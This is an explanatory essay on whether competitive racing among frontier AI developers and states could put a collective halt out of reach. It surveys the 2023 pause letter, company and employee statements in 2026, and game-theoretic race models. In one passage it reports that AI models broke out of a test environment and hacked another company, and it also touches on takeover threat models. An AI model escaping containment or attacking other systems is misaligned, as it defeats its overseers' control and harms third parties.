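# Whether competition can make it impossible to halt frontier AI development

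## What does it mean for a halt to become infeasible?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, do most of that work, chiefly in the United States and China. Many aim to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, and some of the companies' own leaders, think this could end in catastrophe. People have argued over whether to halt the work since an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month stop. Whether a halt will stay possible is a separate question. Companies are racing one another, and so are states. Some people argue that the race could remove every realistic way of stopping before any serious harm is visible, in which case waiting for clear evidence of danger would amount to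 deciding not to stop.

Building a frontier model takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. Compute matters here because outsiders can see it. The chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Better algorithms, the other main source of progress, are much harder for outsiders to see.

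### Halt, pause and pacing

Here, a halt means a stop to building more capable models that binds every developer able to build them. Existing models may stay in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for such a halt, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours one. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. It would also restrict research into better algorithms. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as much compute.

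A pause is a halt meant to be temporary, with a date or a condition for resuming. The treaty draft technically proposes a pause, since it would lapse once developers could build superintelligence safely, though its drafters acknowledge that this may take decades. Alaga and Schuett propose a much smaller pause in *Coordinated Pausing*. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer suspends certain research, and the other developers do the same once notified.

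Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up (Amodei, 2026). As a first step, he said in November that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared such proposals to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver should stop. After reading the November offer, he revised the lower speed from 50 to 85.

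Nobody has settled what pacing would consist of. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause but writes that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Pacing may be politically easier than a halt, but it could be technically harder. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Approval requires some body to evaluate each step, and Carlsmith doubts that rival countries could run such a body without showing each other their algorithms. A pacing scheme that worked by international approval would have the same problem.

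### The claim in steps

1. Developers race. Several companies, and the states behind them, want the strongest models before their rivals have them.
2. The race raises the cost of stopping alone. Whoever stops loses ground, and the others carry on.
3. Time adds actors, dependence and secrecy. More developers become able to build frontier models, more of the economy relies on them, and more of the work moves out of outsiders' sight.
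4. Each of these additions makes a collective halt harder to agree on or harder to enforce.
5. The harm that would persuade governments to halt becomes visible only late.
6. So a collective halt can pass out of reach before the harm is visible.

The end state is competitive lock-in, in which no actor will stop alone and the actors cannot reach or enforce an agreement that would stop them all.

Steps 1 and 2 describe an ordinary collective action problem, for which the usual remedy is an agreement. The claim depends mainly on steps 3 and 4, which say that this remedy is available only for a limited time. Step 5 concerns the order of two events, and the conclusion fails if a frightening but survivable incident comes early enough, or if the will to stop grows faster than the obstacles do. Carlsmith thinks the will to stop could grow that fast, since political will might change dramatically once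 AI starts to transform the world.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry about timing is older than the AI race. Its best-known form is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, society can still control a technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, governments could easily have changed the design and use of cars in 1908, but nobody could foresee the smog or the leaded petrol.

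The lock-in claim goes further than its most cited precursor, because Collingridge says only that control at a late stage is "costly and slow", which is weaker than "infeasible". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) gives a fuller quotation, in which he calls control difficult, "and not rarely impossible", a phrase that Genus and Stirling leave out. But he applies that phrase to controlling technology in general, not to the late stage specifically.

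Collingridge attributed the late stage to entrenchment, meaning that other technologies grow up around the first, so changing one means changing many. He treated competition as a separate obstacle. Genus and Stirling report his view that rivalry between firms, nation-states or regional blocs narrows the options and makes the people in charge less critical, because they compete to go faster along one path and stop looking at others. This is close to step 2. Croy's main criticism of the dilemma also applies to AI. The dilemma assumes that people either know almost nothing or learn too late, but Croy points out that most technologies fall between these extremes and can be predicted with partial reliability. Frontier AI in 2026 looks like such a case, since the people building it are warning about it, though they disagree about how bad the danger is.

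The term "lock-in" comes from economics. W. Brian Arthur developed the idea in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published the well-known version in 1989. His example is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep to one side, the better that side is for the next driver. Chance gives one side a lead and everyone else follows, so the side that wins need not be the better one.

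His formal model works the same way. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B, and each is equally likely to have a natural preference for either. Suppose people who prefer B value it at 10 and A at 6, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Once A leads by more than (10 − 6) / 0.5 = 8 adopters, even people who prefer B choose A, so every newcomer adds to A's lead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the 1989 version, describes this threshold as an absorbing barrier. B has a matching barrier, and a random sequence of arrivals is certain to reach one of the two eventually.

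In Arthur's model, adopters never negotiate, and nobody owns or promotes either technology. He concluded that small inducements to individual drivers would probably fail after lock-in and that policy would have to find other means. Legislation is one such means, and Sweden used it to move all its traffic from the left to the right on one morning in September 1967. Lock-in through increasing returns keeps people from switching when they act one by one. The conclusion in step 6 therefore also requires showing why the developers and their governments could not act together.

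Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) brought the idea of a deadline into AI safety in a forum post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He defined a point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which might come years before any AI held political power. This is broader than losing the ability to halt development, because safety research might still help after a halt had become impossible. One of his examples involves no race between developers. In it, AI-driven persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no warning gets through. He also conceded that influence may decline over years, in which case any single date is an approximation.

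### Three ways for a halt to be out of reach

"Infeasible" covers three different situations, and an argument for one of them is often taken as an argument for all.

A halt may be infeasible in the sense that no actor gains by stopping alone. If a company stops because its newest model alarms its own safety staff, its customers go elsewhere and a rival builds the same thing some months later. In Kokotajlo's starker version, a superhuman system is still contained, nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue what its developers intend), and other developers will have their own before anyone can persuade them not to build one. By July 2026 the leaders of American AI companies were describing their position in such terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that progress might soon require a slowdown and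 that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These incentives, which game theorists have modelled, explain why companies keep going, but they do not show that an agreement would fail.

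An agreement might fail because nobody could verify or enforce it. If Washington and Beijing signed one, each would need to check that the other was not secretly training a model. For now, this is easier because training requires so much hardware. The treaty draft would ban clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored sites. But Carlsmith points out that as algorithms improve, any compute the inspectors miss becomes more useful. A hidden cluster too small to matter when the agreement was signed could matter some years later. Scher and colleagues expect delay in reaching an agreement to make the problem worse, since chips would spread and supply chains would loosen in the meantime.

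Finally, a halt could be infeasible because no government could withstand the political or economic damage. Even with a treaty ready and competent inspectors, share prices, pension funds and tax forecasts would all depend on models that nobody has built yet. Kokotajlo also sketched a scenario in which weak, narrow AIs spread through the economy and earn so much money that opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to overcome. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the same pattern in other technologies, where late attempts at control run into "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" and want it to continue. A halt as defined above would leave existing models running, so dependence on them is not in itself the obstacle. The resistance would come mostly from people who have invested in future models.

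Competitive lock-in requires that stopping alone be pointless and that at least one of the other two obstacles be insurmountable. The obstacles need different remedies. For example, better inspection technology does not ease a government's fear of a market crash, and public panic about AI does not help anyone find hidden chips. The obstacles also reinforce each other, because a state that cannot check whether its rival is complying with a treaty has reason to treat the treaty as a request to stop alone.

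People who want restraint disagree about what is preventing it now. Scher and colleagues believe that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, and say that political will is what is missing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the frontier deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. The two positions are compatible, because a plan can be technically sufficient before anyone has built the tools and institutions it requires. Neither obstacle amounts to lock-in, since people could still supply the political will and build the tools; showing lock-in would require signs that they no longer can.

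No AI system has seized control in any of these situations. Companies and governments could be unable to halt development even if every model obeyed them perfectly. Kokotajlo's title extends "takeover" to include the point of no return, which makes his argument vivid but also makes it easy to confuse that point with an actual takeover.

### Infeasible and undesirable

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. The last two are reasons not to want a halt, even if one were easy. Only the first concerns feasibility, and it assumes the point at issue, because authoritarian states could build AI first only if the halt did not bind them. Amodei added that Anthropic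 would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates the question of whether a halt is feasible from whether it is desirable. He thinks the case for an idealised form of restraint is quite strong, and the case for having the option, which he calls "building the brakes", is stronger still. His doubts about whether restraint would be desirable in practice concern its side effects, especially the concentration of power and the risk of ceding ground to authoritarian regimes. Someone could share all those doubts and still think that losing the option would be a serious loss.

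In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply to Amodei for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) treated whether a halt is feasible as something to find out by trying. Under this plan, the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

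## What followed the 2023 calls for a pause?

In March 2023, a large group of people first asked frontier AI developers to pause, and the developers carried on. If the option to halt is shrinking, the record since then should show it.

### The letter and its six months

In 2023, about a week after OpenAI released the model GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should begin at once, include every key developer and be open to outside checks. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

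More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Few of them worked for the companies that would have had to stop. Early on, the news site The Decoder identified three signatories who were researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Part of the letter's argument came from an OpenAI statement that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. The signatories said that point had come. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, disagreed, saying the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

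No major developer paused. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, announced his own frontier company, xAI, that July. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and that their executives were trapped in a "race to the bottom". By then his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, was putting more weight on regulation. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) recommended that governments register large concentrations of compute, audit powerful systems and license their deployment. The institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, said that political leaders needed the ability to halt development when it became dangerous, and that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

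Governments responded to the wider alarm. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) listed the results after a year: President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. None of these measures capped model capabilities, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Aguirre wrote that AI companies had, if anything, sped up, making vast investments in infrastructure for training larger models.

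### How far the models have moved

A halt in 2023 would have stopped AI at a much lower level of capability than a halt today. One common measure of capability is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* gives figures for the company's own models. In March 2024, a year after the letter, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours, 180 times as long as Opus 3.

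AI models have also taken over much of the work of building AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday. Nobody could have reported similar figures in 2023, but both measure volume, and an agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's.

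Larger training runs account for much of the progress that followed. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, credits it mainly to increasing compute and treats new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way.

Frontier developers passed GPT-4, the letter's threshold, long ago, so a halt can no longer be set at that level. If a halt now left existing models in use, people, including anyone trying to evade it, would still have models that can do a good part of AI research.

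### From a pause to the tools for one

The next big appeal came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the statement as a call for a ban. The prohibition is narrower than a halt, because developers could keep building stronger models short of superintelligence. But it has no end date, so within that scope it goes much further than the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

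The coalition was also broader. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. No head of a frontier AI company is among them. In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from this that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes beyond the published result, because a person can want regulation and still want to win the race.

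The companies had not yet acted on the calls for a pause. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was such a prize that it was "very difficult for human civilization to impose any restraints on it at all", a problem he called "the trap". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted this passage as his bleakest.

In June both leading American companies said they wanted a way out of the competition. Anthropic wrote on 4 June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to slow or pause itself if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a credible pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. It said a pause by one lab was "achievable immediately" but would mainly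 change who was in front.

Anthropic had made a conditional offer, and The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported that people widely considered the condition nearly impossible to meet soon. Some accounts made the offer sound like a bigger step than it was. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described it as a call for the major labs to slow or pause, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* even reported that Anthropic favoured slowing down unilaterally.

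OpenAI followed on 8 June, when Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development "when needed". In the same post, they put building an automated AI researcher first among the company's three main goals. The Star pointed out that OpenAI had been calling for such a body, modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog, since 2023.

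Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fudan University noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its listing only days before its report. That does not make the June statements insincere, but they are weak evidence of what either company would do, because an offer to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until the others accept.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies then published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. Reports of its size differ because people kept signing. It had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists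 of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down, but they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

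Critics objected at once. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories' companies "could just stop". Each of them could, as Anthropic had said in June, but the disagreement is over whether one company's stopping would achieve anything. Other critics suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors, though The Next Web said this motive was unproven. The industry was also divided. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values".

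### The company heads in autumn 2026

Company leaders had mostly talked about slowing down at some later point, but in September several of them said it was time to do so. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had a shared set of safety standards. OpenAI also said that month it would advocate international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop".

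Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after an employee resigned from Anthropic and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

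The other company heads answered within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter. He launched a competitor four months after signing it, which is a reason not to read too much into an endorsement.

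Berkowitz also writes that industry moguls "vowed to limit themselves" that day, which overstates what they promised. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, but Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed an essay. Altman did say in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. If that was the real reason, the decision was costly. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement rare but saw other forces still pushing for acceleration. One sceptic, the former Trump official David Sacks, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that they were after favourable regulation or playing election-season politics.

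In November Amodei went further and outlined a law, though he still rejected a pause. The law would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

### Would a pause in 2023 have achieved anything?

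In his September essay, Amodei also says he thinks the 2023 proposal "made little sense" at the time. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

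This is fairly persuasive as a point about alignment research, since six more months with GPT-4 would have taught researchers little about how groups of autonomous agents misbehave. But the letter's signatories also wanted time for, among other things, safety protocols with independent audits, new regulators, liability rules and the tracking of large pools of compute, none of which requires a model capable of deception. Anthropic's own June report strengthens their case. It says that past arms control regimes took decades to build the necessary infrastructure and trust, and adds, "We don't have that long." If so, 2023 was a better time to start than 2026. But governments could have started without a pause, and six months would not have been enough to finish.

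Aguirre argued in March 2024, well before Amodei's essay, that developers do not know what the next generation of models will be able to do, and that even the careful ones keep experimenting until the danger is evident. He compared this to braking when the car's front wheels are already over a cliff. This objection applies to Amodei's position, because a model that can teach researchers about deception and hacking can also deceive and hack. The Hugging Face incident did little damage, so in that case the lesson came in time. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, so the period in which researchers can learn from models that are not yet catastrophic may be short.

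### Has the option narrowed or widened?

More than three years of appeals have not produced a halt, which can easily be read as a sign that competition has locked developers in. The appeals also asked for less as models became more capable. The 2023 signatories wanted training to stop at once, while the employees of July 2026 wanted someone to build the tools for slowing down later. Pachocki's essay suggests why. He does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, but OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

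However, the appeal's failure shows only that nobody paused, not that a pause was impossible. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause, but no government with a frontier developer tried one. It is also unclear why the companies refused. Tegmark blamed competition, but Amodei says he saw no use for the time. If so, he might have refused even without competitors. Each explanation could be true of different executives, but only Tegmark's supports the claim that competition can make a halt impossible.

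The opposite reading is that a halt has become more feasible, because leaders who ignored or rejected a pause in 2023 now ask for restraint. In 2023 the critics were mostly outside the companies, but by September 2026 the heads of several leading developers had publicly agreed that the frontier was moving too fast. That makes an agreement easier to imagine, but it does not show that they would accept a halt. Amodei still opposes one, and most of what these leaders have said has required little sacrifice from them.

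The means of stopping AI development have changed much less than the willingness to stop. Aguirre said in 2023 that the brakes did not exist, and the employees said nearly the same in July 2026. Meanwhile, the models improved enormously and now do part of the work of improving themselves. Company heads have been willing to stop for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether that will last once restraint becomes expensive. Whatever Sacks's motives, his dare suggests better evidence than another open letter: whether a leading company slows down substantially before anyone forces it to, and whether its rivals then slow down too or take its customers.

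## Why do companies that fear the outcome keep racing?

Some people building frontier AI think it may kill everyone. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He also said he believes Anthropic is trying its best. Perhaps the companies do not mean what they say. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. People who sincerely fear the outcome could also end up racing, and game theorists have several models of how this could happen.

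### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two companies each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome is, with company A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side gains by changing its own choice. Trust does not help, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

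These scores leave out the danger. Suppose a race by either company creates a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Every score except those for mutual restraint then falls by 30%.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.7, 2.8 |
| **A races** | 2.8, 0.7 | 1.4, 1.4 |

Now a company that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2.8. A company that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, with a payoff of 1.4 rather than 0.7, because the disaster may happen even if it holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Both mutual restraint and mutual racing are equilibria. With these numbers, a company should hold back if it is more than about 78% sure that its rival will.

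The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to punish racing or otherwise change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint holds once each side trusts the other, so good verification could be enough. Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but the fear of slowing down alone fits both games. The games differ in how a company would behave if it knew that its rivals had stopped, and nobody has seen that happen.

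The companies' statements do not show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if others verifiably did the same. A company in a stag hunt would make that offer, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could also make it and then cheat. Less encouragingly for voluntary restraint, the law firm Cravath (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer commit to delaying certain potentially dangerous work alone if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That position also makes sense in either game.

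### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which is about carelessness. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

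A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can raise its chance of winning by cutting its safety level, s, slightly. The chance rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and the cut makes those wins less safe. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e × n), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

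For e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities usually increases the risk here, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If everyone knows everyone's capability and e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of just 0.3. But when enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Adding teams also sometimes reduces the risk when teams know only their own capability.

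Enmity may explain how fear can become a reason to race. A company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors will see a competitor's win as dangerous. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that each company might believe this about itself, though they cannot all be right. But no team in the model can choose to stop, so the model is better at explaining why racers cut corners than why they keep racing.

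### When rivals would slow down without an agreement

The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does allow companies to stop. Each of two companies chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When it is above, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk does not fall as that company moves further above the threshold.

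Pacing, in this model, means keeping the frontier level with the safety threshold. For two companies that start level with it, pacing can be an equilibrium if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

- g is the speed at which the safety threshold rises, as a fraction of the companies' top speed.
- α is the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which its profits shrink as its rival's capability grows.
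- The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk.

The right-hand side is the growth the companies give up by pacing. Suppose the unit of time is a year, g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2. Profits grow at 20% a year if both companies race, but only 10% if both pace, because they develop half as fast. Pacing therefore requires an effective hazard of at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year.

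Hubinger's 10% within a decade, spread evenly, comes to about 1% a year, a tenth of what the example requires. The comparison shows how someone could think a technology might kill everyone and still work for a company with no commercial reason to slow down. It cannot show what Anthropic should do, because the example's numbers are invented. The companies in the model care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

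The second cutoff is (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 a year if α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. When the hazard is below 0.1, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.1 and 0.25, both are equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. Both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can get there just by slowing down itself. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns only about 1.5% less than one that races throughout, but that loss is enough to make the leader race against a rival that never slows. Above 0.25, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by holding the frontier at the safe level for a while, even if its rival never slows.

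Faster safety research makes pacing easier. With a constant hazard above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the first cutoff from 0.1 to 0.04. Pacing also requires more of the leader than of its rival, because the leader has to let the company behind race until it catches up.

### The point beyond which they race

In the pacing equilibrium, if the companies are tied and slightly above the safety threshold, both pause until safety catches up. If they are more than a certain distance above the threshold, both race even in this equilibrium.

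Companies keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up. If the frontier is one year of full-speed progress above the threshold and g is 0.5, catching up takes two years. During that time, the companies forgo growth and their existing models remain dangerous. Past the cutoff, they lose more by waiting than they gain from the eventual safety.

This is the closest the model comes to lock-in. The same two companies, with the same payoffs, would have paused earlier but now will not, though the danger is at least as great. Unlike in competitive lock-in, however, both companies prefer racing to waiting for safety once they pass the cutoff, so mistrust is no longer the obstacle, and they would reject that pause even if someone could enforce it perfectly. A government that also counted the public's losses could still want to stop them, and nothing in the model prevents this, because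 the model doesn't include a government.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model internally and deploying it. The rival can't see the model during this delay, so a company can race undetected. With a six-month delay and g = 0.5, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before the rival can respond. When the hazard stays between the two cutoffs, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it, which is one argument for Amodei's proposal to embed such evaluators.

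Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals usually increases the danger. The two models seem to conflict on transparency because they differ in how companies can use the information. If a team chooses its precautions only once, it can use news of a close rival only to decide how many to drop. If companies keep adjusting their speed, they can also respond to a rival's sprint, and expecting that response discourages the rival from sprinting. Frontier developers release one AI model after another, so their situation looks closer to the second case, at least until one of them expects the next release to decide the race.

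### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

Even a company with no rivals would have some reason to hurry, because earlier profits are worth more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate this impatience from the effects of competition. The paper considers three companies moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to devote to getting there. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three.

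When they race, the companies put half their compute into this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a shared rule that maximises their joint payoff, they finish in 69 months and run a 6% risk.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025, just enough to compensate for receiving profits later. A racing company requires about 0.083, some 33 times as much. The same impatience for profits accounts for 0.0025 of that. Another 0.005 arises because each company ignores the risk its speed imposes on the others, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

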